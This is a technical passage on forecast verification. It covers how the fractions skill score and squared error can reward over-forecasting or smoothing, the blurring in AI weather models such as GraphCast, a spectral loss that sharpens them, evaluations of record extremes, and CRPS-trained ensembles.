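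They tried the score on Met Office forecasts with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km, for ten days of showers and thunderstorms in the summers of 2003 and 2004. For the wettest 5% of the map, the 1 km forecasts became useful at a width of 65 km, and the 12 km forecasts at 84 km. The 4 km model improved little on the 12 km one. At scales close to the comparison grid's 5 km cells, all three models had much less skill and differed little, so a cell-by-cell comparison would have hidden most of the finest grid's benefit.

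The finer model wasn't always better. On 27 April 2004 all three models put the rain in the wrong place, and the 12 km forecast, which had some rain farther east, was slightly better than the others. Roberts and Lean found that the FSS matched what they could see on the maps, both on that day and on a day when the forecasts were good.

### Raising the score by forecasting more rain

The FSS can also reward over-forecasting. In the three-town example, where the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, suppose each town is a separate neighbourhood. A map with the storm on A has an expected FSS of 0.40. A map with the storm on both A and B scores 0.67 if either town is hit, for an expected FSS of 0.50. A map with the storm on all three also scores 0.50. If the forecaster must choose between full storms and no rain, squared error instead favours a dry map.

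An extra storm raises the score because the FSS, unlike most skill scores, has no separate reference forecast. It divides the error by the largest possible error, which depends partly on the forecast's own shares. Forecasting more rain may add to the error, but it also adds to the largest possible error.

Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, works out how large the incentive is. His analysis describes the neighbourhood shares with four numbers:

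- m is the forecast's average share divided by the observed average, so it measures too much or too little coverage.
- s is the standard deviation of the forecast shares across the map, divided by that of the observed shares. A low value means a forecast that is too uniform.
- C is the coefficient of variation, the observed standard deviation divided by the observed average. It usually falls as the neighbourhood gets wider.
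- r is the correlation between the forecast and observed shares.

With these, the score becomes

FSS = 2(m + sC²r) / (1 + m² + C²(1 + s²))

A forecast with the right coverage and spread has m = s = 1. If C is 1 and r is 0.5, its FSS is 0.750. Increasing the coverage by about 30%, with everything else fixed, raises the score to 0.768. Cutting the spread instead to about 0.65 of the observed value raises it to 0.774.

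Antonio compares the FSS with the Brier divergence skill score, which Stein and Stoop introduced in 2024. The newer score uses the same squared differences between neighbourhood shares but divides them by the error of an independent reference forecast. In the table, the reference forecast has the right coverage and spread but no correlation with the observations.

| Coverage (m) | Spread (s) | FSS | Brier divergence skill score |
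|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.768 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.774 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.791 | 0.58 |

The Brier divergence skill score does not reward excess coverage. But it is squared error in another form, so it favours a spread equal to the correlation, here 0.5. Neural networks trained on squared error produce smooth maps for the same reason. A forecaster who cuts the spread to 0.5 gains 0.125 under this score, compared with 0.024 for the best cut in spread under the FSS. The last row shows the best result possible under the FSS from changing coverage and spread together.

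These gains arise only when the forecast is imperfect. When the correlation is 1 and the spread is right, forecasting the observed coverage gives the best FSS. The incentive to over-forecast also shrinks in very wide neighbourhoods, where the shares vary little. Antonio finds that over-forecasting can add more than 0.05 to the FSS once the correlation falls below about 0.5, enough to change which of two models scores higher.

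The usual remedy for the coverage problem is a percentile threshold. The verifier marks the wettest 5% of cells on both the forecast map and the radar map, instead of every cell above 4 mm. Both maps then have the same number of marked cells however much rain the model produces. In the three-town example, the forecaster has to pick one town, and A is the best choice. Roberts and Lean used percentiles in 2008 to separate errors of location from errors of amount, and Antonio's result gives another reason to use them.

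But percentiles can hide a serious bias. At a threshold of 16 mm, Roberts and Lean's 12 km model had an FSS of only about 0.05 even at scales above 100 km, because it badly under-forecast heavy rain. With percentiles, it looked about as good as the 4 km model. Someone issuing flood warnings needs to know about that bias. Percentiles also make no sense for events that either happen or don't, and Antonio recommends the Brier divergence skill score for such events.

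Percentiles also don't remove the reward for too little spread. A model can have the right number of wet cells but scatter them too widely, which makes the neighbourhood shares more uniform than they should be. Antonio suggests considering scores that treat the average, the spread and the correlation as separate terms, such as the structural similarity index used for images. With the other terms fixed, each of these scores is best when the forecast has the right coverage and spread. But a real change to a forecast seldom leaves the other terms fixed, as Antonio acknowledges of his own analysis. A smoother map may have too little spread but a higher correlation, so a score with separate terms may still reward smoothing.

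### Use at the European Centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for its member states. As it moved toward a grid spacing of about a kilometre, it ran into the problem that Mass and colleagues had seen in Washington. Its *Newsletter #174* (2023) warned that root-mean-square error may not be the right measure to optimise for a physically realistic model.

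Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, describe ECMWF's tests of the FSS on daily rainfall over Europe. They took a score of 0.5 as a rough lower limit for a useful forecast. With a threshold of 1 mm, the December 2019 forecasts scored above 0.5 at nearly all scales and up to ten days ahead. The June 2019 forecasts fell below it after eight or nine days, even at scales of 100 to 200 km. With a threshold of 20 mm, the forecasts had some skill in winter, but only at short range and large scales, and little in summer. Scores were substantially higher for blocks of three by three grid cells than for single cells, which suggests that many errors were near misses. Haiden and Lledó recommend percentile thresholds when a model produces the wrong overall amount of rain.

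A forecast can pass the limit of 0.5 without being skilful. *How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2025) shows that Roberts and Lean's formula for the useful level mixes two different reference forecasts and applies only to single cells. As a neighbourhood grows, all the shares approach the map's average, and the score rises even if the forecast has the rain in the wrong places. If C is 0.5, for example, a forecast with the right coverage and spread has an FSS of 0.80 when it has no correlation with the observations, and 0.70 when the correlation is −0.5.

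This happened in a real forecast for East Africa on 15 March 2019. The forecast reached the usual level at a width of about 2,500 km, where its shares were strongly negatively correlated with the observed ones. Antonio and Aitchison propose comparing each forecast with a random one that has the right coverage, using the same neighbourhood width for both. By that standard, the East African forecast had skill only at widths below about 200 km. Another forecast two weeks earlier beat the random one at every width, although it didn't reach the usual level until about 100 km.

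The same test makes ECMWF's results for light winter rain harder to interpret. If rain covers 40% of a map, a random forecast with the right coverage scores at least 0.54 at a width of three cells. For heavy, localised rain, a random forecast scores much lower, and a limit of 0.5 is more likely to be too strict.

The FSS is also hard to compute globally, because the grid cells on a sphere differ in size and spacing. Skok and Kosovelj, in *Smoothing and Spatial Verification of Global Fields* (2025), found no earlier use of the score over the whole globe. A straightforward calculation on ECMWF's grid of 6.5 million points took about 11 hours for one map and one neighbourhood size on a single processor thread. They developed faster methods and used them to evaluate ECMWF's global rain forecasts.

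### Training neural networks on spatial scores

Training a neural network directly on a score that gives credit for near misses might avoid the smooth maps that come from squared error. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff ran the most thorough test of this in *Can We Integrate Spatial Verification Methods into Neural Network Loss Functions for Atmospheric Science?* (2022). They trained 336 networks to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead from infrared satellite images. The networks had the same design, a U-net, which combines coarse and fine features to turn one map into another, but each had a different loss function.

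Of these losses, 48 applied one of six scores to neighbourhoods between 1 and 25 cells wide. The other 288 first filtered the observed storm maps to keep only features in a certain size range. Each network gave a probability of a thunderstorm in every cell, and Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff used these probabilities in the scores without first converting them to yes or no.

Several losses produced the extreme forecasts that their formulas reward:

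- The version of the Dice coefficient in this experiment gave probabilities below 5% almost everywhere. For a single cell it equals 1 − |p − y|, the linear score turned upside down, so it has the same pull toward 0% for rare events.
- The critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, gave large areas with probabilities of at least 95%. It also gave very low probabilities at the edges of storm areas, where the networks missed many storms.
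- Peirce's score of 1884 also gave very high probabilities, in keeping with its leniency toward false alarms in Finley's table.

Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff set these aside and kept the 120 networks trained on the Brier score, the log score (which they call cross entropy) or the FSS. They ranked these networks on all 336 measures, grouped by the 40 spatial filters. An FSS-trained network came first for 39 of the 40 filters. But for 20 of those 39, the winner was trained on an FSS with a neighbourhood one cell wide, which gives no credit for a near miss.

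So the success of the FSS here can't come mainly from its neighbourhoods. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff suggest that the double penalty isn't a major problem just one hour ahead, presumably because storms have had little time to move away from where the network predicts them. In a similar experiment two hours ahead, networks with neighbourhoods of 5, 9 and 13 cells did much better than any trained cell by cell. That fits the explanation, but the single-cell FSS network had failed to train properly, so it was a weak baseline.

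Squared error gives too little detail, but very wide neighbourhoods can lead to false fine detail. Some networks trained with squares 25 cells wide produced checkerboards of high and low probabilities. A network can rearrange probabilities within such a large square without changing the average much, so the loss hardly penalises these patterns.

The FSS also rewards inflated probabilities. In the three-town example, with each town as its own neighbourhood, a forecaster who states the honest probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an expected FSS of 0.51. Multiplying them all by 1.70, to 0.68, 0.60 and 0.43, raises the expected FSS to 0.59, although the probabilities now add up to 171% for a storm that can hit only one town. The FSS is therefore not a proper score for probabilities. A wider neighbourhood weakens the incentive to inflate, and one that covers all three towns removes it, because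 the share of towns hit is then always one third.

The calibration results are consistent with this. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff examined six FSS-trained networks in detail, and the single-cell one had the worst calibration. Four of the other five were better calibrated by a statistically significant margin, and all five were about as good as the single-cell network at telling stormy cells from quiet ones. The network that Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff preferred overall used observed maps from which they had filtered out features smaller than 0.1 degrees, or about 11 km.

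Better calibration didn't always mean fewer false alarms. During Tropical Depression Luis in August 2018, a network trained only on the smallest features captured the structure of the storm area best at one time step, but it also gave the most false alarms. A false alarm here was a probability of at least 5% where no thunderstorm occurred. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff would recommend this network to users who want a warning of any possible storm, and a network trained on larger features to users who want warnings only of strong storms.

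## Neural networks trained on squared error and their smooth forecasts, 2015 to 2025

Video researchers encountered the problem of blurry predictions before meteorologists did. A network that predicts the next frame of a video must give one value for every pixel, even when a person in the picture might step left or right. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, pointed out that if a pixel has two equally likely values, a network minimizes squared error by predicting their average, even if that average hardly ever occurs. The resulting blur grew worse the further ahead the network predicted. Training on absolute error instead reduced the blur but didn't remove it.

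Their main remedy was adversarial training. A second network learns to distinguish predicted frames from real ones, and the first learns to produce frames that the second can't tell from real ones. The average of two possible frames is easy to detect because no real frame looks like it. In the three-town example, the second network would reject light rain everywhere and accept a full storm on any one town.

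The adversarial networks were also closer to the true frames. In the moving parts of the frames, the network trained on squared error did worse than a method that repeated the last frame, even on a measure computed from squared error (27.6 decibels against 28.6, where higher is better). A network with an adversarial loss and a penalty on blurred edges reached 31.5. Training a network on a loss doesn't always produce the predictions that minimize it. The adversarial networks also had extra training on larger images, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

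### Rain forecasts that looked "too bland"

*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) applied adversarial training to forecasting rain over the UK. The model takes the last 20 minutes of radar maps and generates maps for the next 90 minutes, in cells 1 km wide. One detector network processes single maps, which discourages blur, and another processes sequences, which discourages sudden jumps.

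With the two detectors alone, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming the rain stays where it is. Ravuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference in each cell between the observed rain and the average of six forecasts. The penalty applies to the average, so each of the six forecasts can still be sharp and put the rain in a different place.

They then ran a blind test with 56 forecasters at the Met Office. For each of 20 cases of medium or heavy rain, each forecaster ranked three unlabelled forecasts, shown in random order beside the radar record of what had happened. One forecast came from the adversarial model, one from a neural network called axial attention, and one from PySTEPS, a standard method that moves the existing rain along and adds random variation. The adversarial model came first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases.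 In interviews, forecasters described the axial attention maps as "too bland", though good on the extent of the rain.

The axial attention network gave probabilities for the rain rate in each cell. Its blandness came from the test's use of the most likely rate in every cell, not from squared error. The dry map of the three towns arose the same way. A third neural network, a U-net not included in the blind test, used absolute error with extra weight on heavy rain, and its maps were even blurrier. After 90 minutes they had only as much variation as radar data averaged over 32 km squares, compared with 16 km for axial attention. After 30 minutes the U-net's figure was 8 km, according to the preprint by Ravuri and colleagues.

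The usual scores gave little sign of these differences, and all three neural networks did about equally well on the critical success index. The ten forecasters interviewed explained their rankings by the rain's location, extent, motion and intensity, so Ravuri and colleagues report that realistic looks didn't sway the forecasters. People's accounts of their own judgements aren't conclusive, but the adversarial model also scored highest in a calculation of what users would save by acting on each forecast. However, the heavy rain it predicted faded by 90 minutes, and it had trouble with isolated showers.

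### Global forecasts

By the end of 2022, neural networks could forecast global weather about as well as the best physics-based model. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) introduced one such network and compared it with ECMWF's operational model, including on extreme weather. A month later, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) introduced another, which beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 measures available for comparison.

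GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Each state consists of 227 values at each of about a million points. The model extends the forecast to ten days by repeatedly using its own output as input. Lam and colleagues trained it with squared error on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2017. They began with single six-hour steps and lengthened the training forecasts to 12 steps, or three days.

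GraphCast had a lower root-mean-square error than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its maps were also smoother, increasingly so at longer lead times. Lam and colleagues write that the training encourages GraphCast to "express its uncertainty" by smoothing, but a user can't tell from the map how uncertain the forecast is. A moderate wind on the map may mean that a moderate wind is nearly certain, or that a gale will pass either there or somewhere else.

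Training on longer forecasts makes the smoothing stronger. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that training ECMWF's neural network on forecasts of up to 72 hours increased the blur, and it describes a trade-off between realistic forecasts and good squared-error scores. Training only on short forecasts can avoid some of the blur, but Lam and colleagues found that this raised GraphCast's errors at long range, and that the reduced blur was only part of the reason.

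### The best spread equals the correlation

Suppose a forecaster predicts how far tomorrow's temperature will be from normal. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure the departures in units that give the true values a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the truth, and both average zero. The expected squared error is then

s² + 1 − 2rs = (s − r)² + 1 − r²

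On the left, s² and 1 are the average squares of the forecast and the truth, and rs is the average of their product. On the right, only (s − r)² depends on s. So for a given correlation r, the error is smallest when the forecast's spread is r times the true spread. Subich, Husain and colleagues use this result in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) to explain why neural networks produce smooth weather forecasts.

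With a correlation of 0.6, the smoothed forecast has an error of 0.64, while a forecast with realistic spread has an error of 0.80. A constant forecast of normal temperature has an error of 1.

| Correlation r | Error with the best spread, s = r | Error with realistic spread, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 |

Smoothing hardly matters when the forecast is very good, but when the forecast's correlation with the outcome is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic spread has a larger squared error than the constant forecast. A sine wave displaced by one sixth of its wavelength has a correlation of exactly 0.5 with the original, which is why one sixth was the break-even point for a misplaced ripple.

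Reducing the spread doesn't reduce the correlation, r. Anyone who knows r can divide the smoothed forecast by it to restore the realistic spread, so a smoothed forecast can still contain a lot of information about extremes.

### Small features and long lead times

A weather map contains features of many sizes, and some are much easier to predict than others. Subich and colleagues therefore separate each map into waves that fit around the globe, from a few very long ones to hundreds of short ones. At each wavelength, let a be the amplitude in the forecast, b the amplitude in the truth and c the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavelength. (The squares a² and b², plotted against wavelength, are the power spectra of the two maps.) The squared error of the whole map is the sum over all wavelengths of

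a² + b² − 2abc

This has the same form as the expression for temperature and is smallest when a = cb. If the coherence is 0.9 for long waves and 0.3 for short ones, the best forecast keeps 90% of the long waves' amplitude and 30% of the short waves' amplitude.

Errors in position explain why short waves lose the most amplitude. Suppose the forecast misplaces the weather by a random distance, normally distributed around zero. The table shows how much amplitude remains in the map with the lowest expected squared error, for two values of the standard deviation.

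| Wavelength | Amplitude kept, errors of about 100 km | Amplitude kept, errors of about 300 km |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 99% | 89% |
| 1,000 km | 82% | 17% |
| 400 km | 29% | 0% |

A position error of 100 km barely changes a wave 4,000 km long, but it puts a zero where the peak of a 400 km wave should be. Position errors usually grow with forecast time, so the smoothing spreads from short waves to longer ones. A cyclone contains both large and small scales, so after a few days its broad area of low pressure remains in the forecast, while the narrow ring of violent wind near its centre largely disappears.

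The network's design makes little difference to this smoothing. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error lost energy at fine scales.

### A loss that stops rewarding smoothness

Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry also tracked how the smoothing developed during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, by measuring its temperature forecasts at wavelengths of about 400 km. After a brief adjustment from random output, the ratio of forecast to true amplitude stayed close to the coherence. The ratio fell quickly at first, as the network learned to remove small features faster than it learned to predict them, and then partly recovered as its predictions of them improved. When training moved on to forecasts of several days, the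 ratio fell again at the longer lead times.

Their remedy starts by writing the squared error at each wavelength in another way:

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude, and the second penalises features in the wrong place. But the second term also contains a, so a network can reduce the penalty for misplaced features by making them weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced ab in that term with the larger of a² and b²:

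(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

Forecasting features weaker than the real ones increases the first term and no longer reduces the second. When the true amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.6, the two losses rank the forecasts differently.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The new loss has no settings to tune and is zero only for a perfect forecast. Subich and colleagues used it to continue training a public version of GraphCast, first on six-hour forecasts and then in stages up to three days. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), compared with about a GPU-year to train similar models from scratch. They tested the result on weather from 2022, which was not in either version's training data.

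Five-day forecasts from the original GraphCast had an effective resolution of 1,250 km, and the retrained model's was about 160 km. Effective resolution is the scale below which a model's output stops being realistic. It is usually much coarser than the grid spacing, which is at most 28 km here. The improvement is large, but the two figures use different criteria. For the original model, 1,250 km is the wavelength at which the forecast has lost 25% of the true energy, a threshold that Subich and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The retrained model has no clear point of that kind, and its 160 km limit is where long forecasts start to have too much energy.

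In long forecasts, the retrained model had more variation at the smallest scales than the atmosphere has, which is a real fault. A version that Subich and colleagues retrained only on six-hour steps had a larger excess, which limited its effective resolution to about 450 km. Its long forecasts were also less accurate at all scales. The final model also had slightly too little energy at intermediate scales.

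Retraining improved forecasts of tropical cyclones most. In forecasts started between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, and the bias grew with lead time. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in ECMWF's analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which ECMWF starts its forecasts, although cyclones in that analysis were somewhat weaker than observed. The two models had equivalent errors in storm position. Both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

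The unchanged track errors make sense, because winds on scales of thousands of kilometres steer a hurricane, and the original model had smoothed those very little. Forecasts of strong surface winds improved while forecasts of temperature extremes hardly changed for a similar reason. Surface temperature depends heavily on elevation, which both models receive as an input, so the original hadn't smoothed it much.

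To check whether the new detail matched the weather or was just noise, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart, into an ensemble. Retraining improved the ensemble's probability forecasts for most variables, but much of the gain came from the extra training rather than the new loss. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the continuous ranked probability score about a week ahead (lower is better) was 162 for the original model, 153 for the retrained model, and 156 after an equal amount of extra training with ordinary squared error. The sharpness did depend on the new loss, since the network with extra squared-error training stayed smooth. Extra training with absolute error made the intermediate scales only moderately sharper.

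Probability forecasts of precipitation were a weak spot, getting worse at short lead times and only slightly better at long ones. Subich and colleagues explain that a sum of waves describes rainfall poorly because rainfall is patchy and can't be negative.

*FastNet* (2025) applied a loss of the same type to a second model and found much more realistic spectra, but a root-mean-square error a few percent higher than with training on squared error. A modeller who judged forecasts only by that error would have rejected the change.

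### Did GraphCast win by blurring?

If smoothing lowers squared error, a smooth forecast can score better than a sharp one without containing more information about the weather. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) demonstrates this with a physics-based five-day forecast of Storm Darcy, which brought heavy snow to north-western Europe in February 2021. Blurring the forecast lowered its squared error.

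Lam and colleagues tested whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead over HRES by blurring both models' forecasts. For each variable, height and lead time, they multiplied the waves of each length by the weight that gave the smallest squared error in 2017, then applied the same weights to forecasts for 2018. HRES needed more blurring than GraphCast and gained more from it, so the gap between them generally narrowed. But GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the 1,380 measures, compared with 90.3% before, so this kind of blurring doesn't explain most of its wins.

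Some of GraphCast's remaining lead in this test may come from blurring more selectively than the filter, which applies the same blur everywhere on Earth and on every day. A neural network can keep predictable details near mountains and coasts while blurring unpredictable ones elsewhere, and it can blur more on days when the weather is harder to predict. Blurring selectively is a kind of skill, because it requires estimating where and when the weather is uncertain, but it is different from predicting a storm's path.

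HRES was also more accurate than GraphCast for several variables in forecasts of 12 to 24 hours, at scales of roughly 200 to 2,000 km. Lam and colleagues noted that blurring can make cyclones disappear from a neural network's forecasts. Storm-tracking methods look for sharp peaks and dips, and if they miss the storms that are hardest to predict, the average error of the remaining tracks falls. The team therefore adjusted its tracking method until it missed about as many cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts as in HRES's. After that adjustment, GraphCast's tracks were more accurate.

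### Record-breaking weather

Critics of these models worry most about extremes, because smoothing weakens them and they matter more than average days. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind around the world. It found that AI models predicted records too rarely and made them too mild, while the physics-based model HRES did better.

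Part of this difference comes from how they chose the cases. They measured errors when a record had occurred, which leaves out false alarms and so creates the forecaster's dilemma. They also tried including cases where either the forecast or the outcome was extreme, but Loveday and Hertneky (2025) point out in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* that this doesn't solve the problem.

Biegert, Zhang (who led the earlier study) and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, on the same 2022 records. HRES tended to do better when they scored only cases where a record occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that emphasise extremes but also count false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records,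 while HRES mostly forecast records that didn't happen.

A single score can't settle how to weigh these failures. One score that Biegert and colleagues used counts only the part of the squared error that concerns values above a threshold. If the threshold is a record of 40°C, a forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C gets 12. This score therefore favours caution, much as scoring only the record days favours exaggeration. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed mainly in calibration, and less in how well they distinguished record days from other days, so a user could correct much of the muting in the AI models' forecasts using past data.

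The damage from smoothing also depends on the variable. Loveday and Hertneky used 32 months of rain-gauge data to compare GraphCast's rain forecasts with those of a physics-based US model with 3 km grid cells. They treated the forecasts in a neighbourhood around each gauge as a set of possible outcomes, so that a near miss got some credit. With neighbourhoods of equal size, the 3 km model was better at predicting extreme rain only at short lead times. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly better at distinguishing heavy rain from other cases, despite its much coarser grid.

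Garg and colleagues derive that models which learn from past data will underestimate records, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a record exceeds past experience. They found that pattern in four events, including the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. But even a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern in events chosen for being extreme. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's average shortfall would grow from 1.33 to 2 as the outcome rose from 2 to 3. So the four events can't show how much of the error comes from a lack of similar cases in the training data.

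Comparing ensembles avoids some of these difficulties, because each model gives a range of outcomes instead of a single map. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI models trained to produce ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. In forecasts half a day to five days ahead, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, but both AI models still had better Brier scores for records.

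When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead of ECMWF's operational analysis, the two AI models lost most of their lead and were worse on some measures. They were ahead again on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though about half the records still exceeded every member of their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF. The study covers one year and only temperature, which is smoother than wind or rain.

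Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES predicted a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. HRES therefore had a much smaller error on records than the ensemble average, although the same physics-based model produced both. So a single run can be more accurate than an average on record days even when neither comes from a neural network, and comparing HRES with GraphCast on those days partly measures the same effect.

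### Is a sharp map more honest?

Wessel and colleagues argue that GraphCast's smooth maps and HRES's sharp ones show different things. GraphCast estimates the mean at each place, while HRES shows one way the weather could develop. A forecaster asked to report the mean would be reporting honestly by giving the smooth map.

By that standard, the sharpened GraphCast exaggerates. If the coherence at some scale is 0.6 and the forecast has realistic spread, a feature forecast at 10 degrees above normal will, on average, turn out to be 6 degrees above normal. The maps that Subich and colleagues show for Storm Eunice, which struck Europe in February 2022, fit this description. Both versions of GraphCast have very similar small-scale structures, but they are stronger in the sharpened one.

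The sharpened map is the best estimate with its departures from normal scaled up, so it isn't quite a picture of one possible future either. Such a picture would require adding random variation of the right size to the smoothed forecast. For the temperature forecast with a correlation of 0.6, the result would have realistic spread but an expected squared error of 1.28, twice the smoothed forecast's 0.64, just as a random storm had twice the error of the averaged map in the three-town example. The sharpened forecast has an error of only 0.80 because it contains no random draw. Subich and colleagues write that a physically plausible forecast must have the right amount of energy at each scale, but that this doesn't guarantee plausibility.

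The sharpened map is still better for some purposes, such as estimating how strong a hurricane will be. An average over all the places the hurricane's centre might pass is weaker than any of the possible storms. The retrained GraphCast estimates the strength better and predicts the track no less accurately. For a particular coastal town, though, the sharpened map may show violent wind or hardly any, without indicating that the storm could pass 125 km away. The smooth map gives a better estimate of the town's average wind, but it doesn't give the chance of destructive wind.

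The sharpened map is more realistic, but it can mislead readers who don't know that its details may be in the wrong place. Neither map gives the probabilities that the town needs. The radar model of Ravuri and colleagues can estimate them by generating many sharp maps from the same starting point and counting the share that show heavy rain over the town.

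## Ensembles trained on the continuous ranked probability score, 2024 to 2026

Weather services estimated probabilities by counting forecasts long before neural networks could generate weather maps. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs one model 50 times, each from a slightly different estimate of the current weather and with random changes to the model during the run. If 15 of the 50 runs predict destructive wind in a coastal town, the forecast probability is 30%.

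The percentages are trustworthy only if, over many forecasts, the standard deviation of the ensemble's members matches the root-mean-square error of their average. If the members agree to within a degree but their average is usually off by three, the ensemble is overconfident.

### Fifty copies of a smooth map

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that most of the first neural-network ensembles used networks trained on squared error, and that these ensembles tended to have too little spread. The three-town storm shows why. A network trained on squared error predicts 8, 7 and 5 mm of rain for the three towns. If forecasters run it 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, it produces nearly the same map each time, and none of the maps shows a storm.

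Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather has two parts. The average outcome differs from one plausible starting map to another, and the actual outcome varies around the average for any given map. A network that outputs only the average leaves out the second part, however many times it runs.

In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) built such an ensemble from GraphCast to compare with their own model. The usual perturbations of the starting conditions gave too little spread, so the researchers added further random perturbations. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the measures.

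Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, perturbed the network instead of its input. They multiplied the weights of four trained networks by random factors close to 1, using a different set of factors for each member. This required no retraining and recovered much of the missing skill. Ten days ahead, the skill scores were 0.04 to 0.13 below those of the best network trained to produce ensembles, on a scale where 0 matches climatology and 1 is perfect. But the best place to add the noise differed between networks. The perturbations also tended to shift a member's whole map up or down, which gave the global average too much spread. Training a network to produce the right spread avoids this trial and error, but it needs a score that rewards spread.

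### A score with two distances

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a forecast distribution for a single quantity, such as the rain at one town. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For any one z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will there be at most z mm of rain?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible thresholds. Each of them is best, on average, when the forecaster states an honest probability, so the CRPS is strictly proper too (for distributions with a finite mean).

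The same score can be written with distances instead of thresholds:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the average absolute error of the draws, and a forecaster scored on it alone could minimise it by putting every draw at the median. The second term subtracts half the average distance between draws, which offsets the error that spread adds to the first term when that spread reflects real uncertainty. If the forecast is a single value, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

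The factor of one half makes the true spread optimal. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean. The expected CRPS is 0.80 if the forecast has no spread, 0.61 with half the true spread, 0.56 with the true spread and 0.66 with double. If the score subtracted the whole distance between draws, the forecaster could improve it without limit by widening the forecast.

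Suppose tomorrow will bring either no rain or 20 mm, at even odds. A forecast with those odds is on average 10 mm from the outcome, and its draws are on average 10 mm apart. CRPS subtracts half the distance between draws, so the expected score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. A forecast of a certain 10 mm is always 10 mm from the outcome and has no spread to subtract, so it scores 10 mm. Squared error would favour the 10 mm forecast over a random draw from the first forecast, as it did with the three towns.

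### The fair version and its loophole

During training, a network generates only a few members at a time, and the score has to be estimated from them. For M members x₁ to x_M, the ordinary estimate is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) ΣΣ|xⱼ − xₖ|

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so the average distance between members comes out too small. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M².

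The correction matters most in small ensembles. For the normal distribution above, the spread with the best expected score under the ordinary formula is 38% of the true spread with two independent members, 63% with four, and 96% with 50. Under the fair formula, the true spread scores best in every case, which makes it practical to train with as few as two members.

In the rain example, two ensemble members drawn independently from the true distribution have an expected fair CRPS of 5 mm, the same as the full distribution. If one member is dry and the other wet, their average distance from the outcome is 10 mm, and the second term subtracts 10 mm, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 if both members are right. If both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, the score is 20 mm.

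| Two members | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
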